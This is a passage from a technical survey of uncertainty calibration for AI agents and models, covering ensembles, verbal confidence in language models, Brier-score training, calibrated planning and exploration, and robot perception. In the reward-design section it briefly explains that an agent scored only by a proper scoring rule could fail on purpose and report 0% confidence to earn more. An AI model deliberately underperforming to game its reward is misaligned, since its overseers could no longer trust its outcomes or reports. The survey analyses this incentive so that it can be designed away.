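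This depends on a sensible measure of distance. Two photographs of the same pavement in sun and shade may have very different pixels, while adding a thin chain across the path changes only a few. The formula for v also ignores the measured values, so surprising measurements don't make the model less certain unless someone refits ℓ or s². The exact calculation is also slow, taking time proportional to the cube of the number of examples. Ovadia and colleagues tried faster approximations but found them hard to train on 37 million online advertisements or on pictures with 1,000 possible labels.

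### Dropout and ensembles

An ensemble can estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several networks, which start from different random weights and train separately on the same data. Its confidence in a label is the average of the probabilities its networks give that label. If three of five networks give "clear" a probability of 95% and the other two give it 5%, the ensemble's confidence is 59%. The networks tend to agree on pictures like those in the training data because they all learned the same labels, but nothing in training makes them agree on unfamiliar pictures.

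Dropout gets a similar effect from one network by randomly switching off some of its units. Each pass over the same picture then gives a slightly different result, and the user averages several passes. BatchEnsemble also uses fewer resources than a full ensemble, since its members share almost all their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, using the same 18-layer design for each method.

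| Method | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | ECE, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, heavily corrupted pictures | ECE, heavily corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
| Ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 |

The ensemble had the lowest ECE on both kinds of picture, but its ECE was about 30 times as high on corrupted pictures as on ordinary ones, which testing on ordinary pictures alone would not have revealed. BatchEnsemble did little better than a single network. In a separate test on handwritten digits, its members made nearly identical predictions, so their average had the same errors as each member. In one test, dropout was no better than a single network at distinguishing photographs of house numbers from the categories it had trained on (AUROC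 0.884 for dropout, 0.893 for the single network and 0.924 for the ensemble).

Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) argues that much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes from this extra computation, and recommends comparing methods that use equal computation. But size alone doesn't seem to explain the advantage. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the width of single networks, calibration on moderately and heavily distorted pictures didn't improve. They also found that five networks gave most of the benefit of a much larger ensemble.

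Artificial distortions may be a poor guide to real changes, such as a hospital buying a new scanner. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested 420 networks on eight tasks with real changes of this kind. The best-calibrated systems were ensembles of networks that had started from large pretrained models. Under changed conditions, recalibrating each network before averaging their predictions worked better than recalibrating the average. For a single network, adding a few unrelated pictures to the calibration set helped most.

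Methods that improved calibration under changed conditions often worsened it on familiar data. A method that simply lowers confidence everywhere would have this effect, because the lower confidence suits difficult images but is too low for easy ones. An agent that can't tell which kind of image it has must still choose between being overconfident on difficult images and underconfident on easy ones.

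### A second model that predicts errors

Another approach is to train a second model on the first one's mistakes. Given a question and the first model's answer, the second model outputs the probability that the answer is wrong. In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025) built an agent from Llama 3.2 11B, an open language model from 2024, and trained a second copy to detect the agent's errors. The agent solved school math problems with a calculator and answered series of questions about a text.

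When the second copy scored each step separately, it detected errors with an AUROC of 0.907 on the math problems and 0.952 on the text questions. Without this training, the same language model reached only 0.676 and 0.613, and the agent's own verbal confidence reached 0.546 and 0.624. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on labeled errors rather than from having a second model check the steps.

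Those labels take work to produce. Mavi and colleagues had GPT-5 mark the answers and checked a sample by hand. During training, the error detector saw the correct answers to all earlier questions, but in use it saw the agent's own answers, including wrong ones. Behavior cloning has the same weakness. The detector still did well in these tests, but a changed agent might make different errors and would probably need new labels.

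### Asking a language model

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* with four models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are now old. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when their answer was wrong, and rewording the request made little difference.

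Longer reasoning improved calibration when it made the answers more accurate. But on questions the models got wrong however long they reasoned, it made them more confident. Between the shortest and longest reasoning settings, average confidence on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Because accuracy on these questions is zero, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals average confidence and rose by the same amount.

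Agreement among samples gives a confidence estimate without asking the model to state one. The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it generates answers, and calculates the share that match the most common answer. If eight out of ten match, the confidence is 80%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. More samples make the estimate more precise but require more computation.

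Agreement reveals a mistake only if the model's answers vary from one sample to the next. If a model has learned the wrong date for a battle, it may give that date all ten times and get a confidence of 100%. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which works like the T in temperature scaling but applies to the choice of each word. At a temperature close to zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so agreement is high whether or not the answer is right.

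A third option is to have the model review its own reasoning. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model the original reasoning and answer, and asked it how likely the answer was to be right. The copy could change the confidence but not the answer. Neutral instructions slightly increased the average ECE, but telling the copy to look for flaws reduced it. Review improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on hard factual questions, but it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its confidence reports between 90% and 95%.

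Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not discrimination, so the experiment doesn't show whether review would help an agent decide which answers to check.

### Predicting errors in a learned value function

Methods that estimate confidence in a single answer don't directly give the probability that a whole task will succeed. Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards, have long used a related quantity, the value function V(s), to predict the total future reward from situation s. Sherstan, White and colleagues proposed in *Introspective Agents* (2016) that an agent should also learn how much to trust such predictions.

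After each step, the agent compares its prediction for the old situation s with the reward r it received plus its prediction for the new situation s′:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Sherstan and colleagues suggested training a second predictor on the squared errors δ², and additional predictors on how often the agent visits a situation and how much the predicted quantity varies. The agent can learn all of these from its own experience, without anyone labeling its attempts.

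In one example, a robot on a three-by-three grid predicts the colors of the surrounding walls. It spends most of its time in the upper left corner, where the left wall's color stays the same but the upper wall's color keeps changing. The predicted error stays high for the upper wall, so the robot can learn to trust only its prediction for the left wall. If it based its confidence only on how often it had visited the corner, it would trust both predictions.

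The paper illustrates the idea but has no measured results. None of the three quantities is a probability of success, and a small δ doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Suppose an agent predicts a reward of 0.9 at every step along a corridor that ends at a locked door. With γ = 1, every δ is zero until the agent reaches the door, because each wrong prediction agrees with the next.

### Calibrating a finished run

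*Agentic Confidence Calibration* uses a record of which runs succeeded to train a small model, in a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. The input is the probability that the agent's language model gave to each piece of text it wrote during the run. The method reduces these probabilities to 48 numbers. They describe how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within each step, what it was at the first and last steps, and how long the run was. If x is the list of these numbers, the confidence for the run is

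C = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))).

The method fits the weights w and the constant b to runs labeled as successes or failures. A penalty keeps the weights small or, in the reduced version, sets many of them to zero. Labeled runs are hard to collect, so a model with few parameters has an advantage. When trained on 100 to 400 runs, the method had lower average errors than neural networks that took the probabilities directly as input, and its results varied much less.

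The next table compares the reduced version with two simpler methods on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

| Method | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | Last Exam: ECE | Last Exam: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
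| Last step's text probabilities, with temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

The largest improvement in ECE came with almost no improvement in ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent seems to have failed most questions, so a method could get a low ECE mainly by learning to report low confidence. Temperature scaling probably left the ECE at 0.436 because it can't move a yes-or-no probability below 50%.

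A calibrator trained on one kind of task may fail on another. After training on SimpleQA, the reduced version had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the 0.082 it got after training on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA, however, its ECE was 0.304, compared with 0.102 after training on GPQA. A version trained on seven datasets that didn't include GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, was better calibrated on GAIA than a version trained on it (ECE of 0.118 versus 0.142), although its AUROC was lower (0.647 versus 0.686).

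These tests scored complete runs, and some of the strongest signals came from the last step. A supervisor could use the score to decide whether to accept an agent's work, but it would come too late to prevent an unrecoverable error. The paper proposes applying the same calculation to unfinished runs.

### Scoring each step

Mavi and colleagues compared two ways of checking a task with several steps. One gives the whole response a single score. The other estimates each step's probability of error and flags the response if any estimate exceeds a threshold. In the text-question task, which averaged 13.5 steps, the agent got 81.2% of individual steps right but only 16.1% of complete series.

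Scoring each step instead of the whole response raised the trained error detector's AUROC from 0.689 to 0.952 on the text questions and from 0.843 to 0.907 on the math problems. But it didn't help every scorer: when GPT-4.1-mini, which had no special training for the job, checked the math, its AUROC fell from 0.880 to 0.670. The AUROC of a score based on the agent's own text probabilities fell from 0.649 to 0.395. Mavi and colleagues suspect that the calculator's replies, which become part of the agent's text, distorted those probabilities.

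Scoring each step separately can also reveal mistakes in responses that end with a correct answer. In 60 of 879 math problems, the agent reached the right answer through faulty steps. The trained detector flagged 60% of these cases when it scored steps and 37% when it scored whole responses. However, a user who cares only about the final answer would count those flags as false alarms.

Scoring a response by its worst step understates the chance of an error somewhere in the response. If each of 20 independent steps has a 5% chance of error, the worst step's score is 5%, but the chance of at least one error is 64%. The score can help rank responses of similar length, but an agent can't use it directly as task confidence in the handover rule.

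### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can also teach an agent to report task confidence directly. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a language-model agent report after each action the probability that its current attempt would succeed. Training scored each report by the attempt's final outcome.

The reward comes from the Brier score. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each report earns

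R = 1 − (c − Y)².

Suppose the true chance of success is p. The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p. The agent therefore gets the highest expected reward by reporting the true probability, which makes the reward a proper scoring rule. If p is 70%, the expected reward is 0.79 for reporting 70%, 0.75 for 90% and 0.70 for 100%.

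Some reasonable-looking rewards don't encourage honest reports. One example is 1 − |c − Y|, where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This reward is higher for reports closer to the outcome, but if the chance of success is 70%, an honest report gets 0.58 on average and a report of 100% gets 0.70, so the agent does best by exaggerating. A reward for success alone gives the agent no reason to report any particular figure.

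A proper scoring rule can still encourage bad actions if it is the only reward. An honest agent with a 40% chance of success expects a score of 0.76, but if it fails on purpose and reports 0%, it gets 1. Hathidara's live training also gives one point for success, so an honest agent's expected total is p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p². This total increases with p, so the agent no longer gains by failing on purpose.

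In the first experiments, Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model from 2024, on recordings of its own earlier attempts. The tasks were household chores (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). After training, the AUROC of its confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

| Tasks | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC using only step number and output length |
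|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

In two of the three environments, a forecast based only on step number and output length did better than the trained confidence. But the trained confidence also contained information that those two numbers didn't. After Hathidara removed the part that step number and output length could predict, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained confidence was close to chance. The WebShop results are uncertain because the test recordings contained only about 20 steps from successful attempts.

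Hathidara then trained the agent while it was doing household tasks, with six attempts at each task. Across four versions of the reward, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts. That share is lower than the agent's success rate, which was about 20% both before and after training, because failed attempts have more steps.

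None of the four versions used the Brier reward alone. The simplest one added 0.4c(1 − c), which favors reports in the middle of the scale. The report with the highest expected reward is then (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of p. If p averages 5%, these reports average 18%, close to the 16% this version reported. The extra term may therefore explain why its ECE stayed at 0.115. Two versions that instead rewarded reports for differing from the average for the same task had ECEs of about 0.05.

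Training also improved discrimination in the first three steps of an attempt, where the step number does not help predict the outcome. AUROC for these steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the most confident 10% of these early reports, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Training helped the agent recognize which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same household task, however, training had not detectably improved the agent's ability to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. In live text adventures, the agent became somewhat better at this in the first three steps, though part of that gain may have come from learning to state its confidence in the required format. The trained agent's confidence reports could therefore help it decide which household tasks to hand over at the start, but they are weaker evidence that a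 particular attempt has gone wrong.

### What each method needs

| Method | Outcome labels | Repeated answers or extra models | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or Platt scaling | Yes, on examples not used in training | No | Raw scores or label probabilities |
| Gaussian process | Ordinary training labels | No | Full model |
| Dropout | Ordinary training labels | Several passes per input | Network's units |
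| Ensemble | Ordinary training labels | Several networks | Ability to train them |
| Second model | Yes, for the first model's answers | One extra model | No, if it reads only text |
| Verbal confidence | No | No | No |
| Agreement among samples | No | Several answers per question | No |
| Review of reasoning | No | One extra answer | Written reasoning |
| Predicted value errors | No, learns from rewards | Extra predictors | Learning errors |
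| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Yes, for complete runs | No | Text probabilities |
| Trained step-by-step scoring | Yes, for steps | One extra model | No, if it reads only text |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | Yes, for every training attempt | Several attempts per task in live training | Ability to retrain the agent |

The methods that need no outcome labels can be used on a new task immediately, but checking their calibration still requires outcomes. Calibration is hardest to check for rare, unrecoverable errors. Suppose a robot has approached 300 staircases without falling. If its true risk were 1% per staircase, it would still have a 5% chance of never falling in 300 approaches, so this record can't firmly establish that the risk is below 1%.

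## Calibrated models in planning and exploration

To choose between driving on and waiting, the delivery robot has to predict what each action would lead to. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience to make such predictions. Its model assigns a probability T̂(s′ | s, a) to each state s′ that could follow action a in state s. The agent simulates different courses of action in the model and takes the first step of the best one.

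The model is calibrated if, for every probability p, each next state s′ follows in a fraction p of the cases in which the model gives it that probability. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) was an early direct test of whether calibration helps an agent plan. The systems tested are now old, but the paper's theorem and its limits still apply.

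### Recalibrating a learned model

Malik and colleagues add a recalibration step to the usual training loop:

1. The agent plans with its current model, acts, and adds what happened to its record.
2. It splits the record into a training set and a calibration set.
3. It trains the model on the training set.
4. It fits a recalibrator to the model's predictions on the calibration set.
5. It corrects the model's probabilities with the recalibrator and goes back to step 1.

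For a quantity such as a shop's daily demand, the model predicts a whole distribution, and the recalibrator checks where in that distribution each actual outcome fell. If demand was at or below the model's 10% point on 25% of days, the recalibrator relabels that point as the 25% point. It fits an increasing curve to make this correction along the whole scale. Demand should then be at or below the corrected 10% point on about 10% of days, at or below the corrected median on about half of days, and so on.

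### What the theorem guarantees

Let σ(s) be the long-run share of time that an agent following policy π spends in state s. The value of the policy, V(π), is the agent's expected discounted future reward, averaged over states with weights σ(s). Malik and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that, for problems with discrete states, V(π) is the same in the model as in the real world if the model is calibrated on the situations and actions that π produces.

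Let g(s′) be any number that depends on the next state s′, such as its reward. The theorem rests on the lemma that a calibrated model's average prediction of g equals the actual average of g. By the same reasoning as for a single decision, the model's average probability for s′ equals the actual frequency of s′. Multiplying both by g(s′) and summing over all next states gives the lemma.

The proof of the theorem has a gap. It uses the model to predict one step, then uses the true value of the next state. A planning agent doesn't have the true values and has to calculate values with the same model.

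The lemma also closes the gap. It implies that if the simulation starts with state frequencies σ, the frequencies are still σ after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. The average reward at every step is then the true average r̄, and with a discount of γ both values equal r̄/(1 − γ). However, the theorem therefore guarantees very little, because the agent could calculate r̄ from its past rewards without any model.

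Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step on the pavement and 0 for each step in the gutter. Wherever it is now, its chance of being on the pavement next is 90% if it drives slowly and 50% if it drives fast. It has picked its speed by tossing a coin, so it has been on the pavement 70% of the time. A constant forecaster that predicts 70% whatever the robot does is perfectly calibrated. It gives the coin-tossing policy its true value, which is 7 with a discount of 0.9. However, it gives both speeds the same value, so the robot can't use it to discover that always driving slowly would raise the value to 9.

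The theorem also doesn't cover the kind of calibration used for continuous quantities. A model can be calibrated in this sense and still get even the average wrong. Suppose that for half of a shop's items, the model's forecast is spread evenly from 0 to 10 units, while actual demand is spread evenly from 5 to 10. For the other half, the forecast is spread evenly from 0 to 100, while demand is spread evenly from 0 to 50. Over all items, demand is below the model's 10% point 10% of the time, and the same match holds at every other percentage. But the model predicts an average demand of 27.5 units, and the true average is 16.25.

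*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap between averages and individual values. The paper studies the training objective of MuZero, a game-playing algorithm that plans with a learned model. If the model is probabilistic, this objective can lead to wrong values even when the model is perfect. A correction makes the average value right, but planning needs the value of each state to be right, and the correction doesn't guarantee that.

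Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic model is enough for an agent to look one step ahead in a random world, if the model predicts a state whose value equals the average value of the states that could follow. In their experiments, probabilistic models still did better in some environments.

### Calibration under a changed policy

A calibrated model can even rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose the pavement is icy half the time, but the model doesn't account for ice. The robot's record comes from a policy that drove fast on 90% of dry stretches and 10% of icy ones. The table gives the robot's chance of staying on the pavement.

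| Speed | Dry | Icy | Average in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99% | 80% | 81.9% |
| Fast | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |

A model that predicts an 81.9% chance of staying on the pavement when driving slowly and 90.5% when driving fast is perfectly calibrated on this record. Driving slowly is safer on both surfaces, but driving fast looks safer in the record because the robot did it mostly on dry ground. If the robot plans with this model, it always drives fast and stays on the pavement 72.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% under its old policy.

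Malik and colleagues' loop can correct this mistake, because the agent adds its new experience to the record. After a round of fast driving as long as the original record, the figure for fast driving falls to 78.5%, and the robot switches to driving slowly. This works well if the robot can get out of the gutter, but not if it can't recover from going off the pavement.

A model that gives the right probabilities for every state and action stays calibrated under any policy. If a model has only been shown to be calibrated on data from one policy, it may be miscalibrated under another, especially for actions that the first policy rarely took.

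### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that content recommendations can be self-fulfilling, while traffic forecasts can be self-negating. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a more dangerous example from medicine. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with late-stage cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those with the best predicted survival, who are the patients with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps most.

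Suppose the two groups are the same size, and that with radiotherapy, six-month survival is 60% for patients with slow-growing tumors and 30% for those with fast-growing tumors. A model that reports these figures is calibrated. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 10%. The model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.77 because the groups now differ more. Someone who monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model had improved.

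Checking calibration would reveal the change, because the model still predicts 30% survival for a group in which 10% survive. But the model would also lose its calibration if the new policy saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one and now treats patients according to a calibrated model. They prove that the model stays calibrated only if, for each group of patients, the treatment doesn't change or has no effect on the outcome. A loss of calibration can therefore be a sign that the new decisions changed outcomes, but it doesn't show whether they helped. They recommend models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment, which is also what a planning agent needs.

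*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that calibrated forecasts always exist and can be found efficiently, even when forecasts influence outcomes. But they can be the least accurate forecasts available. In the paper's example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and just above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated if we pool the two forecasts, but has a Brier score of about 0.25. Always forecasting 0% is wrong by one percentage point, but gives a Brier score of 0.01 because the event then happens only 1% of the time.

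*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) presents a method that keeps forecasts calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, including one that reacts to the forecasts. The method tracks past errors and picks each forecast so that no outcome can push the total error further in the same direction. Miscalibration falls in proportion to 1/√T after T outcomes, so halving it takes four times as many outcomes. An agent could use this method to keep its predictions calibrated while its policy changes, but the guarantee covers only outcomes that occurred, not those that other actions would have led to.

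### Exploration

An agent explores when it tries an action partly to learn what happens, and overconfidence can prevent this. If the robot's model assigns zero probability to a shortcut being open, the robot never tries the shortcut and never collects the data that would reveal the error. The model can therefore be perfectly calibrated on everything the robot does and still be wrong about the shortcut.

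Malik and colleagues tested recalibration on an exploration method called LinUCB. In each round, the agent sees some information, picks one of several actions, and observes the reward for that action only. LinUCB scores each action by

predicted reward + α · standard deviation,

and takes the action with the highest score. The second term favors actions the agent knows little about.

Suppose an agent scores each route by adding α standard deviations to its predicted reward. Route A has a predicted reward of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, while route B has 0.40 and 0.15. With α = 1, the scores are 0.60 and 0.55, so the agent takes route A. If the true standard deviations are three times as large, the scores become 0.80 and 0.85, and the agent should try route B. Recalibration can therefore change the agent's choice even when it multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor,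 although tripling α would have the same effect here.

The table shows the average total reward over ten trials. The last column is the reward for always taking the best action.

| Data | Without recalibration | With recalibration | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,232 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1,176 | 1,175 | 1,202 |
| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | 3,122 |
| Covertype | 558 | 678 | 1,200 |
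| Adult | 131 | 199 | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | 1,200 |

Recalibration made no real difference on the synthetic data, which fit LinUCB's assumption that rewards depend linearly on the information the agent sees. On the four real datasets, where this assumption can fail, recalibration increased the reward, though the gain on Mushroom is uncertain because results varied a lot between trials. Even with recalibration, the agent earned at most 57% of the best possible reward on the real data, because a linear model can't represent these problems well. Recalibration partly compensated for the poor model, but a better model might have increased the reward much more.

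Calibrated predictions for each action can also fail to show which action is worth trying. Suppose an agent can play ten slot machines, an example adapted from *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021). Nine machines pay 1 on a random half of plays. The tenth pays 1 either every time or never, and both are equally likely. The right prediction for the first play is 50% on every machine, but the agent should start with the tenth, because one play shows whether that machine always pays. The agent stays with the tenth machine if it pays and switches to another if it doesn't. Over 100 plays, this strategy earns 74.75 on average, compared with 50 for playing only the other machines.

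An agent can recognize the tenth machine if it predicts several plays together, because the chance that two plays both pay is 50% on that machine and 25% on the others. As with the parcels and the coin, the probabilities of single events don't show how the events are related.

Wen and colleagues prove that good joint predictions are enough for efficient exploration. Their agent imagines τ future outcomes for each machine, draws a set of payout rates that fits them, and plays the machine with the highest rate. Let ε be the error of its joint predictions, measured by a statistical distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With K machines and T plays, the agent's expected shortfall compared with always playing the best machine is at most

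√(½ K T log K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) T.

The first term grows more slowly than T, so its effect per play shrinks as T grows. The second term stays at K/√(2τ) per play, which is small only if the agent looks far ahead. With ten machines, reducing it to 0.1 takes τ = 5,000.

The same problem affects neural networks. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), methods that performed similarly on single predictions differed clearly when they had to predict ten outcomes together. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that even the best possible single predictions can lead to decisions no better than random guessing.

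Researchers who prove guarantees for exploration often use the word "calibrated" in a much stronger sense. An example is *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026). If f is the true next state, μ the model's prediction and σ its stated uncertainty, the paper requires

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β · σ(s, a)

for every state and every combination of actions, at all times, with high probability. The factor β widens the band around the prediction. Without this condition, the paper notes, the model's uncertainty does not provably guide exploration. Agreement with observed frequencies isn't enough, because the condition also covers states the agent has never visited.

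### Ordering stock and controlling simulated robots

In Malik and colleagues' most practical experiment, an agent ordered perishable goods for a shop. The experiment used sales data for the 100 best-selling items at a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A neural network with dropout predicted demand for the next five days. The agent simulated 5,000 random sequences of orders and placed the first order of the best one. Each wasted item and each missed sale deducted 1 from the reward. The heuristic in the table kept stock at 1.5 times the expected demand.

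| Method | Wasted items | Missed sales | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with recalibration | 7,466 | 9,327 | −16,793 |
| Planning without recalibration | 3,148 | 17,358 | −20,506 |
| Heuristic | 13,699 | 11,817 | −25,516 |

Recalibration reduced losses by 18% according to these figures, although the paper's text gives 14%. Without it, the agent ordered too little, so it wasted less but missed many more sales. The heuristic missed fewer sales than the uncalibrated agent but wasted over four times as much. The heuristic's orders would have been better than the uncalibrated agent's if a missed sale mattered more than about 1.9 times as much as a wasted item. The recalibrated agent missed fewer sales and wasted less than the heuristic.

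The experiment took demand from historical sales, which the agent's orders couldn't affect, so a demand forecast that was calibrated under one ordering policy was calibrated under all of them. This may not hold for a robot, because its movements affect what it has to predict.

Malik and colleagues also tested three simulated control tasks, using an ensemble of networks as the model. The recalibrated version did at least as well as the original on all three. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from calibration, because the recalibrated model's predictions were also more accurate early in training on cart-pole balancing, the one task they examined closely. The graphs plot the highest reward so far, so they can't show whether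 performance later dropped.

Malik and colleagues concede that an uncalibrated model can still work well if it ranks the agent's actions correctly. But miscalibration can also make the ranking wrong. In the stock experiment, if the model underestimates the chance of high demand, small orders look better than large ones.

### Errors over long simulations

A model that is calibrated for one step may not be calibrated over many, because it has to predict each later state from its own earlier predictions. *HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) compared ways of carrying uncertainty forward. Three of them use an ensemble of networks. The "expectation" method passes on only the average prediction, moment matching combines the networks' predictions into a single bell curve at every step, and trajectory sampling simulates many futures, picking one of the networks at random for each step. The paper's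 own method, also called HopCast, makes a single prediction and corrects it with errors that occurred in similar past situations.

The HopCast paper measured calibration error on five simulated systems, including a predator-prey model, by summing the squared differences between expected and observed coverage for nine prediction intervals. It then used HopCast for planning in four control tasks and compared its rewards with published results for the other methods.

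| Method | Average calibration error | Cart-pole | Pusher | Reacher | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopCast | 0.046 | 181 | −45 | −44 | 7,170 |
| Trajectory sampling | 0.075 | 183 | −46 | −43 | 7,100 |
| Expectation | 0.21 | 180 | −48 | −44 | 5,700 |
| Moment matching | 0.68 | 181 | −46 | −45 | 200 |

HopCast's calibration error was 39% lower than that of trajectory sampling, but the two methods earned almost the same rewards. The worst-calibrated method did about as well as the others on three of the tasks, but failed badly on half-cheetah, where the choice of method mattered most. These results suggest that once calibration is fairly good, improving it further adds little reward, though the evidence is indirect because Shahid and Fleming did not measure calibration on the control tasks themselves.

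Planning makes model errors worse because the agent looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0.5, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but the best-looking plan will typically have an estimate of about 0.75. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe this problem as model exploitation. They limit how much the model can overstate a policy's reward by a bound proportional to

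Σₜ γᵗ Σₖ Dₖ,

where the outer sum runs over the steps t of the simulation and the inner sum over the steps k up to t. Dₖ is the largest difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones at step k, within the region where the agent uses the model. If this difference is the same at every step and there is no discounting, doubling the length of the simulation roughly quadruples the bound.

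Short simulations keep the bound low, but they make the agent shortsighted. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead stop a simulation when the networks' predictions of the next step differ too much, or when too much uncertainty has built up. The agent can then plan further ahead in familiar situations than in unfamiliar ones.

A method called Infoprop corrects trajectory sampling's tendency to exaggerate randomness. Suppose random changes in a robot's position have a variance of 1 per step, and disagreement between the networks adds 0.5. After 100 steps, trajectory sampling gives a variance of 150 instead of 100. Infoprop shrinks each sampled deviation from the average prediction to two thirds of its size, which reduces the variance per step from 1.5 to 0.67. It then adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.33, for a total of 1. More disagreement between the networks requires more fresh noise, and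 Infoprop uses the amount of fresh noise to decide when to end a simulated trajectory.

With Infoprop, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional controller. In a related method for safe exploration, the agent treats leaving the well-known region as a failure and learns to avoid actions that would take it outside. This method had about a hundredth as many failures as comparable methods, although it doesn't guarantee safety. Both methods depend on the networks disagreeing where the model is wrong. They don't need the amount of disagreement to be a calibrated probability, because engineers can set the stopping threshold separately. But if all the networks make the same mistake, the simulation continues as though the model were right.

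## Experiments with robots and vehicles that see through a classifier

The planning agents in the last section mostly knew their current state. A robot with a camera must infer its state from images, usually with a classifier, so a wrong label can ruin a plan even if the robot's model of the world is perfect. Since 2013, roboticists have tested whether more accurate confidence in those labels leads to better decisions.

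### Introspective classifiers

Grimmett and colleagues began in 2013 with five classifiers then common in robotics: two support vector machines, two Gaussian-process classifiers and LogitBoost. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin, and Platt scaling converts the distance from that boundary into a probability. LogitBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Both methods use a single boundary, while a Gaussian process averages over all the boundaries that fit the training data, so its confidence falls towards 50% far from the data.

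In 2016, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, added a random forest, which averages 500 decision trees, and the informative vector machine, a faster approximation to a Gaussian process. All seven methods are now old. The paper measured uncertainty by normalized entropy, which for two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

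This is 1 for a report of 50%, 0.47 for 90% and 0.08 for 99%.

The researchers trained the classifiers to distinguish stop signs from "no lorries" signs, and all seven did so without error. They then showed the classifiers five kinds of road sign that belonged to neither class. Both possible labels were wrong, so a good classifier should have been very uncertain.

| Classifier | Average uncertainty on unfamiliar signs |
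|---|---|
| Gaussian process, linear | 0.73 |
| Gaussian process, non-linear | 0.72 |
| Informative vector machine | 0.72 |
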